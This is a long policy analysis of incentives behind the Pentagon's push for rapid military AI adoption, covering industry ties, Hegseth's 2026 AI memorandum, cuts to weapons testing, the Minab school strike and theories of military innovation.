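Officials are more likely to hear from companies about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects examples from nearly a decade. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the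 United States. In 2022, Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal.

Transformer identifies Jacob Helberg, the USCC commissioner who said that China was racing toward AGI, as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the government.

Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, so it has its own reasons to dislike the race. Transformer's examples show that companies used the China argument to win contracts and avoid regulation, but not that officials needed to learn it from companies. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper was himself warning technology companies about China's ambitions and asking them to help the military, and the official who heard Altman's pitch was not persuaded by it.

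### Venture capital

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and make most of their money from the few that grow very large. They have invested heavily in defense technology, though estimates of the total vary because there is no standard definition of a defense company.

| Measure | 2025 figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investment, PitchBook's estimate | $49 billion | Up from about $27 billion in 2024 |
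| Venture investment, Reagan Institute's figure | $56 billion | Up 83% |
| Federal contract money for 100 leading investor-backed firms | $4.3 billion | Up 22% |
| Leading defense technology firms' share of Pentagon contract dollars | 0.8% | Up from 0.4% in 2023 |

The PitchBook estimate appears in the Bulletin, and the figure for contract money comes from Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). The Reagan Institute calculated the share of contract dollars, which appears in Newswav's *America’s $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Hides a Critical Weakness*. In Hoff's *America Can’t Win Tomorrow’s Wars with Yesterday’s Defense Budget*, the institute's policy director complains that a share below 1% is far too small.

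The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that "nontraditional" companies received more than $120 billion in Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2025. But Toh and Ayoub point out that the law defines "nontraditional" so loosely that even the giant contractors often qualify. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how AI startups are doing.

In 2025, investors put roughly ten times as much money into defense startups as the leading ones received from the government, betting that much bigger orders would follow. Mela Louise Norman, a venture capital partner who was deputy chief of staff to Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, is unusually open about this in CNAS's *Defense Tech's Big Test* (2026). She explains that a venture fund usually has about ten years to pay back its investors, and that defense startups can deliver the returns it needs only if the Pentagon and Congress keep buying no matter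 which party is in power.

A former official who joins such a fund may have more at stake than one who takes a salary from Lockheed Martin, because a share in a small company can become very valuable if Pentagon orders grow. This gives her a strong reason to tell her old colleagues to buy faster. The prospect of a similar job could also influence officials who are still in office. The Times confirmed that many of the 50 people it found were still in contact with the Pentagon.

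Investors may be responding to the Pentagon's plans instead of shaping them. C4ISRNET's *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026) attributes the record funding to rising military budgets, especially in Europe, and to the success of drones in Ukraine. If investors had already captured the Pentagon, their companies should be getting much more than 0.8% of its contract dollars. Older contractors have more established support. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* describes the armed services and many members of Congress as "doggedly attached" to existing weapons.

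### Looser rules on prices and testing

Industry's influence is easiest to see in the rules for buying weapons and software. A 1962 law, the Truth in Negotiations Act, requires contractors to certify their cost and price data on large contracts that lack real competition. Two think tank researchers, Toh of the Brennan Center and Gledhill of the Stimson Center, warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (October 2025) that Congress was about to weaken the law. Defense contractors broadly supported the changes, and technology companies were also asking for easier rules. Congress then raised the threshold for certified data from $2 million to $10 million per contract and exempted nontraditional contractors.

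Supporters argue that the paperwork delays contracts and scares off new companies. Toh and Gledhill reply that most Pentagon contracts were already exempt, so the paperwork can't explain most of the delays. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite TransDigm, a spare-parts maker that kept 95% of its contracts below the old threshold between 2017 and 2019. This and other loopholes helped it make $20.8 million in excess profits.

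Companies have also pushed for "other transactions", agreements that skip most of the normal contracting rules. Schmidt recommended them in 2019 as chair of another Pentagon advisory board, and in 2023 Sankar urged the Senate to encourage them. The Pentagon's spending on them grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In 2025 Hegseth told the department to buy software through these agreements or another fast method by default.

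But Pentagon officials wanted this before companies did. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained in September 2001 that the Pentagon's rules drove businesses away. In 2015 a later defense secretary, Ash Carter, opened a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley to court technology companies. Lauren Dailey, an Army contracting specialist there, spotted a new provision that let the Pentagon move straight from a prototype to large-scale production under these agreements. She later explained that the Pentagon was not even "an important minority buyer" in Silicon Valley and had to change to attract companies. Officials and companies shared a goal and helped each other reach it.

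The Senate's version of the 2025 defense bill included a faster route that relied heavily on companies to test their own products. Hegseth had already halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons. Poor testing has been expensive for the Army. In 2018 it gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $22 billion for augmented reality headsets. Four years later, auditors found that the Army still hadn't decided how well soldiers had to like them. The Army spent about $1.5 billion without getting a design that worked, then handed the project to Anduril.

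These changes help companies sell AI to the military but don't directly affect how fast OpenAI or Google trains its next model.

### Learning about AI from the people who sell it

Some officials have to rely on companies to tell them what AI can do. In 2022, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office found that when it asked contractors about safety and ethics, they often left out basic details of how their algorithms worked. The department lacked the staff and tools to check, and depended on vendors to monitor themselves. Palantir used public money to build the Maven Smart System, the department's most famous AI system, but owns it and licenses it to the military, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

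An official who learns about AI mainly from sales demonstrations will hear more about what it can do than about how it fails. She may honestly conclude that the military is moving too slowly. Similarly, Schub found that Cold War advisers' departments affected what they knew more than which side they took.

But dependence on a company doesn't make officials obey it, as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows.

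Defenders of close ties think the real problem is that government has too few technical experts. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, blames the shortage on pay caps, slow hiring and rules that force new officials to sell their investments. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a part-time reserve of technologists, much like the Army's arrangement with its four executives. If the government can't match AI labs' salaries, borrowing their engineers may be the only way to get people who understand frontier models.

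Hartung and Fisher doubt that contractors hire former officials for their expertise. They cite a study by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, which found that over 90% of senior officials who joined the arms industry worked as lobbyists. That is a good argument against the usual justification for companies hiring retired generals, but a weaker one against the government hiring engineers, whose technical knowledge is scarce there.

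### Which came first, the view or the job?

Even if everyone with industry ties favored faster AI, the ties might not be the reason. Companies may hire people who already agree with them. Or people who know a lot about AI may be both more enthusiastic about it and more attractive to employers.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 officials favor faster AI, and that companies hire 50 of them, 45 of whom already favored it. In a survey, 90% of those who joined industry would then favor faster AI, compared with 48% of those who stayed. It would look as if working in industry had changed officials' views, even though nobody had changed their mind.

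Stanley's career fits this explanation fairly well. He ran Project Maven in 2021 and 2022, then served as chief data officer for the Pentagon's intelligence office before joining Amazon. He was already enthusiastic about military AI by then, though working at Amazon may have strengthened that enthusiasm. Chhabra was working to restrict China's access to advanced chips before he joined Anthropic, and still supports those restrictions there. Mattis promoted Theranos before it paid him anything, though he could have been hoping for a job.

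Researchers could get better evidence by comparing officials who later joined AI companies with colleagues of the same rank who didn't, using decisions both groups made while in government. If the first group had been unusually generous to their future employers, and only in the last year or two before leaving, the prospect of a job would be a likely reason. Researchers could also study the effects of a rule change. Hartung and Fisher want longer waiting periods before officials can work for contractors. If Congress imposed these on only some ranks, and only the affected officials became tougher on companies, that would be strong evidence that the prospect of future jobs influences decisions.

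Counts of retired generals who join defense and technology companies can't show whether those ties shape official positions, because they record where the generals went but not what they believed beforehand. The case studies follow some people over time, but mostly people whom critics already suspected.

### The companies don't agree with each other

Technology companies want different things from the government. Anthropic wants strict export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls misguided. The head of Google DeepMind has argued for a new agency to oversee frontier AI. Some OpenAI employees support a political fund that campaigns for stronger regulation, although Brockman helped start the fund that opposes candidates who want to slow AI down. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse military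 use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

Pentagon officials did not soften their opposition to a slowdown when Amodei and other lab heads called for slower development in September 2026, which suggests that they don't take their views on the question from the frontier labs that supply them. The executives may have made the call because it was popular, expecting the government to reject it, but even then, officials weren't repeating the labs' public position.

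Officials might instead be listening to Palantir, Anduril and their investors, who have pressed hardest for the military to move faster. But those companies would lose less from a pause in frontier training than from a cut in Pentagon orders, because they could keep selling their existing products during a pause.

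## Do careers inside the agencies reward speed?

Most officials never join a contractor or a venture fund, but nearly all of them care about their next post and what their boss thinks of them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued orders that changed what the Pentagon's leaders measure and reward, which gave people inside the department strong reasons to adopt AI quickly. The orders are a much weaker explanation for why officials oppose a slowdown at the frontier labs.

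### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum that Hegseth sent to senior leaders on January 9. Much of it concerns which numbers officials must report and to whom.

Hegseth began with seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including the chatbot site GenAI.mil and AI agents that help commanders plan campaigns and carry out strikes. Each project has a single leader, who had six months to produce a first demonstration. Every service, regional command and defense agency also had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own. CDAO ranks this larger group of projects "by speed and impact" and reports every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the technology chief.

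Somebody always comes last in a ranking, even if every project is going well. A leader who spends four months on testing will look slow in four monthly reports before anyone can tell whether the testing was worthwhile. Speed will probably count for more than impact, because a deployment date is easy to check and the effect on a war may take years to judge.

CDAO must also measure how quickly the seven main projects get AI to their users. Other measures cover how much people use each system and what it does for the mission, and these will largely decide which systems keep their funding. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, criticize the Pentagon for now measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth did ask for measures of mission impact. But he didn't ask for a count of errors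 or accidents, so a popular tool that is often wrong could score well for some time.

The memorandum also requires CDAO to arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Hegseth's reason is that soldiers shouldn't have to rely on models that are months or years old. Because the 30 days start at release, the department has to fit its own testing into that time unless it gets early access.

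Michael's new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Any office that refuses a CDAO request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. Michael therefore both hears complaints about slow reviews and receives the speed rankings. Another memorandum issued that day made his post the department's only chief technology officer position, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

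The Pentagon's head of program evaluation will review the funding of military exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy. That gives commanders a reason to include some AI even when they want to practice fighting with the networks down.

In the memorandum, the "blockers" are rules and processes. Three days later, speaking at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, Hegseth added people: "We will take a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress." He listed testing among the barriers, which he said the department would treat as "operational risks". Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account of the speech, describes these people as "naysayers" whose work is meant to create barriers.

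### What "imperfect alignment" means

In the memorandum's most controversial sentence, Hegseth wrote that the risks of "not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a model does what its developers and users intend. If Hegseth used the word in this sense, he was accepting that some military AI would not behave as intended.

The word also has an ordinary office meaning, which is getting people and plans to agree. Hegseth uses "aligned" this way elsewhere in the memorandum, when he ties his strategy to Trump's AI plan. The controversial sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, with nothing nearby about how models behave. So he may only have meant that projects should start before every office has agreed to them. But he never defines the word, and the technical meaning is hard to rule out in a document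 about frontier models.

On either reading, Hegseth applied one judgment to very different systems. A chatbot that gets a travel rule wrong does little harm, while an AI agent that gives bad advice about a strike can get people killed. One could reasonably put speed first for the chatbot and not for the agent. He gave no estimate of the risks of either.

### Four jobs under the new rules

A program manager who agrees to an early launch moves up the rankings and has a better claim to next year's money. If she asks for more time, she may have to explain why to the deputy secretary. Hegseth wants projects where "failure accelerates learning", so she can expect to be forgiven for a quick failure. If a flaw takes three years to appear, someone else may have to deal with it, because she may have moved to another post or a job in industry by then.

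A tester has a harder time showing what she achieved. If she finds a flaw and engineers fix it, everyone can see the delay, but nobody can count the accidents she prevented. She can protect herself by approving the system with a list of caveats, which keeps the program on schedule and leaves a record that she raised the problem.

The lawyer keeps some power, because the board can't waive a law. But many limits on military AI are only department policy, and the board's authority seems broad enough to waive even the directive on autonomous weapons. Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, which removes the limits that companies used to set. This makes the lawyer's opinion of what is lawful more important, but it has also become riskier to give an unwelcome one. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force,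 and said he didn't want military lawyers to be roadblocks.

An intelligence analyst can please commanders by supplying targets quickly, while asking for another look at an old target slows everyone down. Accurate work can also endanger a career. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency found that US strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting Trump. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Hegseth and the White House were furious. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The order of events doesn't prove that he lost it because of the finding, but analysts could easily conclude that he did.

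A simple calculation shows how much these pressures can matter. Suppose a tester thinks a system has a probability q of containing a dangerous flaw. Holding it up costs her D, in irritated superiors and a worse reputation. If she approves it and the flaw hurts someone, she pays B in blame, but only if investigators trace the harm back to her, which has probability t. Looking only at her career, she should hold the system up when:

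q × t × B > D

Let B be 20 and t be 25%, so the left side equals 5q. In a slow bureaucracy where her penalty for delay is only 0.1, she will hold up anything with more than a 2% chance of a dangerous flaw. If monthly rankings raise the penalty to 1, the threshold rises to 20%. If investigations also become rare or secret and t falls to 5%, she gains nothing by holding up a system even when she is certain it has a dangerous flaw.

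These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out conscience, the reason many testers take the job. But the formula does show that a change in the rules can make an overcautious tester reckless without changing her opinion of the system.

### Cuts to the offices that say no

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found redundant and nonessential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

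GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
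| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources differ on how many civilians the office had at the start. A defense official told Vincent that it had 82. Members of both armed services committees cited GAO's figure of 126 authorized posts in a letter to Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026). By any of these counts, the office lost well over half of its civilians within weeks. It had regained some by January, mostly for space and cyber work.

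The office also cut the number of weapons programs it oversees from 265 to 173, but the load still rose from about three programs per civilian post to nearly four in January 2026, after the partial recovery. Some staff received programs in fields they didn't know. Hegseth had also ended the office's contractor support, and for about two months its staff struggled to access test data that a contractor managed. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Robert Behler, who ran the office in Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires, according to CBS News.

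These cuts matter for AI because many new military systems will depend on it, but they weren't a response to AI. They covered all major weapons and came seven months before the AI strategy. The services can also develop weapons through a faster route called the middle tier. In February 2026 the testing office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, and GAO reported concerns that the services might be using fast routes to avoid tests.

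Congress responded by requiring Hegseth to request enough money for the office to do its job. But by the end of July 2026, the office had removed all its annual reports from its website. If outsiders can't read about a failed test, an official who ignored it is less likely to be blamed.

Hegseth also dramatically scaled back an office Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. ProPublica reports that the administration fired inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, and lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force.

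### Does AI work lead to promotion?

The next defense secretary could quickly withdraw Hegseth's rankings. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Rosen argued that peacetime military innovation depends on a slower process, in which respected senior officers create a path for younger ones to reach high rank while practicing a new way of fighting. Without that path, ambitious officers avoid the new specialty, and it is never represented among senior leaders.

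The US Navy's aircraft carriers are one of his main examples. Admiral William Moffett ran the Navy's aviation bureau from 1921 to 1933 and kept pilots inside the regular Navy, where they could compete for senior posts. A 1926 law then reserved command of carriers for aviators, so officers who wanted a carrier had to learn to fly. William Halsey, later a famous admiral, earned his wings at 52. In Britain, the air force controlled naval aviation for most of the same period, so naval officers had much less to gain from flying.

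Rosen's theory implies that change takes about a generation, because the young specialists need time to become admirals. It also implies that a civilian like Hegseth can help but can't bring about the change by decree.

Evidence on AI careers is thin. The Army has a new robotics specialty for warrant officers, and in December 2025 it created a career field for officers who specialize in AI and machine learning. Both are too new to have produced any generals. In his memorandum, Hegseth offers special hiring and pay for technical recruits and tells every service chief to appoint an AI lead, but he says nothing about promotion. The four technology executives who became lieutenant colonels in 2025 did not rise through the ranks, so their appointments are little evidence that AI work helps serving officers get promoted.

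The best test would compare the promotion rates of officers who did AI work with those of similar officers who didn't. That would have been difficult even for the Pentagon, because government auditors found in 2023 that it hadn't defined who belonged to its AI workforce.

Testers' career prospects have clearly worsened. Hegseth's order left the testing office with at most one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career civil servants, and the deputy directors at that rank lost their posts. GAO, as quoted in the U.S. Senate letter, found that these deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs. If Rosen is right about ambition, losing these posts could do more lasting damage than the staff cuts, because talented testers now have few senior posts to rise to.

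### Who pays for haste: the Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182. The school shared a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, according to Just Security. Cohen's sources said that within a week, the military's initial reviews indicated that the United States was responsible.

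The intelligence was out of date. Cohen reports that the targeting databases contained warnings about this, and that senior commanders bypassed them and approved strikes anyway. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that the note went unseen and that the military's systems didn't share information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials, but the accounts are consistent and suggest that the military had the information it needed to stop the strike.

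It's well established that the military used the Maven targeting system, which included Anthropic's Claude, heavily that day, but there is no public evidence that AI chose the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had built over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had missed new walls, a separate entrance and public information about the school. But O'Connor cites press reports in which US officials blamed both over-reliance on AI and old intelligence.

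Both accounts could be right. People may have put the school on the list, while Maven helped set a pace at which nobody rechecked it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. But commanders rushed the opening strikes of earlier wars without AI, so the pace alone doesn't show that Maven made the difference.

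According to members of Congress, an officer from outside Central Command, which ran the war, submitted an investigation in April. The command held on to it. By early July, nobody had asked DIA for the detailed review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the investigation had replaced that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. In a July 13 letter, senators demanded the full findings and a plan to prevent another such strike (U.S. Senate, 2026). Trump told Fox News he doubted there could be "a conclusive report".

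As of November 26, the Pentagon hadn't released the findings, and none of these accounts names anyone it has disciplined. It may have punished people in secret. But as far as other officers can tell, commanders who bypassed warnings have gone unpunished for nine months, while Kruse lost his job after his agency produced an unwelcome assessment. This looks like a very low t in the tester's formula.

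The military seems to have changed its methods. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

### The case for the reforms

That response supports one of the best arguments for Hegseth's approach, which is that slow adoption can also kill people. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Those children might be alive if the military had adopted automatic checks of old targets a year earlier.

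Delay also harms US troops. In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq asked for 1,169 vehicles built to survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon didn't make such vehicles a top priority until 2007, after Robert Gates became defense secretary. Officials who hold up a useful system rarely face an inquiry, because it's hard to show which deaths it would have prevented. The tester described this old bureaucracy as one where a 2% chance of a flaw is enough to stop everything. Hegseth was right that somebody had to make officials face more consequences for delay.

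GAO also wanted faster methods. In December 2025 it found that the Pentagon's testing policies often failed to bring in testers early or to test in repeated rounds, so problems surfaced late, when they are expensive to fix. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with another five, but by August 2026 it hadn't carried out any of them, according to the letter from the armed services committees. Hegseth had also cut the number of testers, which makes it harder to bring them in earlier.

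His rankings also treat all fast adoption alike. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". A tool that removes schools from target lists could earn as much credit as one that adds targets, but only if someone measures mistaken strikes. Reporting the number of serious errors alongside deployment dates would keep the pressure for speed and let testers show the results of their work.

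None of these measures directly rewards an official for opposing a slowdown at the frontier labs. If the labs paused, CDAO would have no new models to install, so it could still meet the 30-day rule. But an official who publicly supported a pause might look like one of Hegseth's blockers, which is a good reason to keep quiet. Like most of the AI money, these rules came too late to explain why John Sherman rejected a pause in 2023. Hegseth justified the rules by saying that military AI is a race, so the career pressure on a program manager in 2026 comes partly from her leaders' stated view of the country's rivals.

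## If the incentives favor speed, why do the armed services adopt AI slowly?

Hegseth's orders reward speed, but the armed services were slow to adopt new technology long before he arrived. Laser-guided bombs worked in Vietnam well before US forces used them widely. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) blames such delays on long testing, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine (the official guidance on how to fight).

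The strongest objection to the incentive explanation is that if officials favor whatever helps their part of the organization, pilots and ship captains should want to hold AI back, because it could take over their jobs. This objection holds for much of the military, but other people in the same department can still gain from promoting AI.

### Eight barriers

In August 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published Steckler's study of what slows the US military's adoption of AI. He used autonomous drones as his case study because he considers them among the hardest kinds of AI to field. He drew on his years as an Army aviation officer and interviewed people from the Pentagon, the Ukrainian military, defense technology companies and universities. He sorted the obstacles into eight groups.

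| Barrier | An example from the study |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform roughly 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the lab |
| Culture | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for their helicopters |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed a drone and another managed its munition |
| Politics | Members of both parties fought for years to keep a troubled warship program because of its manufacturing jobs |
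| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing | The Navy's Fire Scout drone first flew in 2013 but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019 |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis put off an AI software update, unsure about using the system in combat |
| Oversight | In Afghanistan in the late 2010s, pilots could wait up to an hour for permission to fire |

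Self-interest explains the cultural and political barriers well, but not weak onboard computers or a shortage of batteries, which would delay adoption even in an army where everyone supported AI. So slow adoption is weaker evidence of resistance than it first appears.

The study doesn't measure how much delay each barrier causes. It also includes one case in which the military moved quickly. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later.

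### Apaches and Shadows

The best evidence of resistance comes from Steckler's own branch. In 2006 Army commanders in Iraq teamed drones with Apache attack helicopters. A.T. Ball, who commanded the aviation brigade, said missions succeeded up to 95% of the time when the two worked together, compared with 80% when each worked alone. His task force kept experimenting and fitted the mix of aircraft to each mission.

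In 2014 the Army tried something that looked similar when it put Apache helicopters and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command, mainly to fill the gap left by an old scout helicopter it was retiring. It picked the Shadow because soldiers already knew it and the manufacturer had designed it to work with the Apache. The drones were meant to find targets for the helicopters. An officer in the first squadron to deploy with both aircraft said the aim was to give Shadow operators a "gun pilot mentality", but the Army showed no interest in changing how the helicopter pilots thought.

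The pairing worked badly. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Apache crews were already overloaded, and working with the drone from the cockpit gave them one more thing to troubleshoot. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, said infantry units had valued the drone as a scout, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

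The Army kept the program going until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing it would end the program, the Army was still publishing papers about how well it worked.

In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation center, dismissed the idea of investing in more drones and was open about what aviators stood to lose: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." His objection is a clear example of Halperin's point that agencies protect their essence.

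Crews flew the Shadow remotely, so this case is more about drones than AI. But it shows that a service can praise a new technology for a decade while changing very little. Officers had reason to report success because the Army promoted those who did, and junior leaders had few ways to say that the drone was useless.

### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, Biden's deputy defense secretary, promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The initiative, Replicator, was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. It would buy mostly "attritable" drones, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them.

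The Pentagon had apparently fielded only hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) repeats that number, which comes largely from T.S. Allen, who had run the project. Allen said his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left that summer and had "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Pentagon declined to give a figure. Allen considered the mission accomplished, as Maher reported in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (2025).

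Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years, but Hicks gave it no separate budget. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), an insiders' history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, explains why. In July 2023, Senate appropriators had objected to the Pentagon starting new programs between budgets, and they wanted the services to control purchases. Hicks also hoped that if the services ran Replicator themselves, they would keep buying drones after she left. As defense secretary, Robert Gates had used a central task force to rush surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan, which got results but left the services' own buying offices largely unchanged.

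The drawback of this plan was that the services had great influence over what Replicator bought. They nominated the candidates, often from their existing programs, and Hicks approved the final list. Steckler interviewed two officials who had worked on the initiative, and both blamed bureaucratic hurdles for its poor results. A committee of the services managed the selection, and its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. The team also had to use existing contracting arrangements instead of faster ones.

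Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which fly into their targets and explode. They cost roughly $100,000 each and had performed poorly against electronic jamming in Ukraine, where most attritable drones cost less than $1,000. Small Ukrainian drones might not fly far enough to be much use in the Pacific, but the Congressional Research Service raises the same doubt about the systems the Pentagon chose.

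Hicks expected resistance, so the memorandum she circulated described how the initiative would work but left out its name and its focus on drones. She wanted to keep anyone from weakening the plan before she announced it. At the first big meeting, one service's leaders wanted a definition of "attritable" that wouldn't conflict with their other modernization plans. For the second round of purchases, Hicks told most of those nominating a system to pay for it themselves. Hicks and Sherman saw this as a way to make the services feel responsible for the drones, but it also gave each service a reason to nominate something it already wanted.

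Congress and manufacturers also caused delays. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed one for 2025. American factories had trouble making drones in large numbers, and still did a year later. In the first round of its Drone Dominance program, the Pentagon planned to pay $5,000 per drone, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. By August 25, 2026, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, and only three of the 11 companies had finished. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) attributes the delay to a lack of parts. The program delivered far more drones than Replicator, and faster, but still missed its schedule for reasons that had little to do with military culture.

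### When do militaries change?

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen compared how France, Britain and Germany prepared for war in the 1920s and 1930s. He argued that military organizations rarely innovate on their own, because new ways of fighting disrupt their routines and make the future less predictable. They change mainly after a defeat, or when civilian leaders fear a rival enough to intervene. Civilians usually lack military expertise, so they look for mavericks inside the services to help.

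Posen's best example is British air defense. Royal Air Force leaders preferred bombers, but in the late 1930s civilian ministers pushed them to buy more fighters. Those fighters, guided by radar, won the Battle of Britain in 1940. Stephen Rosen gave the ministers less credit because the air force had already been working on air defense for years. He thought innovation depended more on officers' promotion paths than on civilian pressure.

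Applied to AI, Posen's theory predicts that the services will move slowly in peacetime, that civilians will do most of the pushing, and that a defeat would speed up adoption. This fits the American record fairly well. Gates wrote that he couldn't understand why it was so hard to persuade Air Force leaders that drones were part of their future. Hicks and Hegseth, who later pushed for drones, were also civilians. According to Steckler, senior leaders in Ukraine at first looked down on small, cheap drones but changed their minds when they were losing ground. Ukraine has since cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks.

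But civilians can be just as reluctant. When Gates proposed a crash program to buy thousands of mine-resistant vehicles, he found that "not a single senior official, civilian or military" supported it.

Posen's theory also offers some support for the strategic explanation. He argues that civilians override the services they lead because they fear a foreign rival.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, proposed a different theory, called adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organization must change to use it. Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but a military can add them without reorganizing everything else. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet older militant groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, generally didn't take it up.

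On this theory, chatbots should spread quickly through the Pentagon, since they are cheap and fit into existing offices. Large drone fleets should spread slowly even when well funded, because they require new units, training, supplies and rules for sharing the airspace. A rich military with a long record of success could fall behind a poorer one with fewer established habits to change.

Horowitz later served as a Pentagon official while Hicks was planning Replicator, and Hicks and Sherman call his advice on what was technically feasible "especially influential". But the program ran into the kind of difficulty his theory describes. It brought no changes in doctrine or organization, so units received new drones without guidance on how to use them.

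### Who gains and who loses

The incentive explanation can still hold if the people who gain from AI are different from the people who lose. A deputy secretary gets attention for announcing a drone program, and a new AI office gets staff and money, but a helicopter battalion may lose its helicopters. The same department could then oppose limits on AI and still adopt it slowly, without anyone acting against their own interests.

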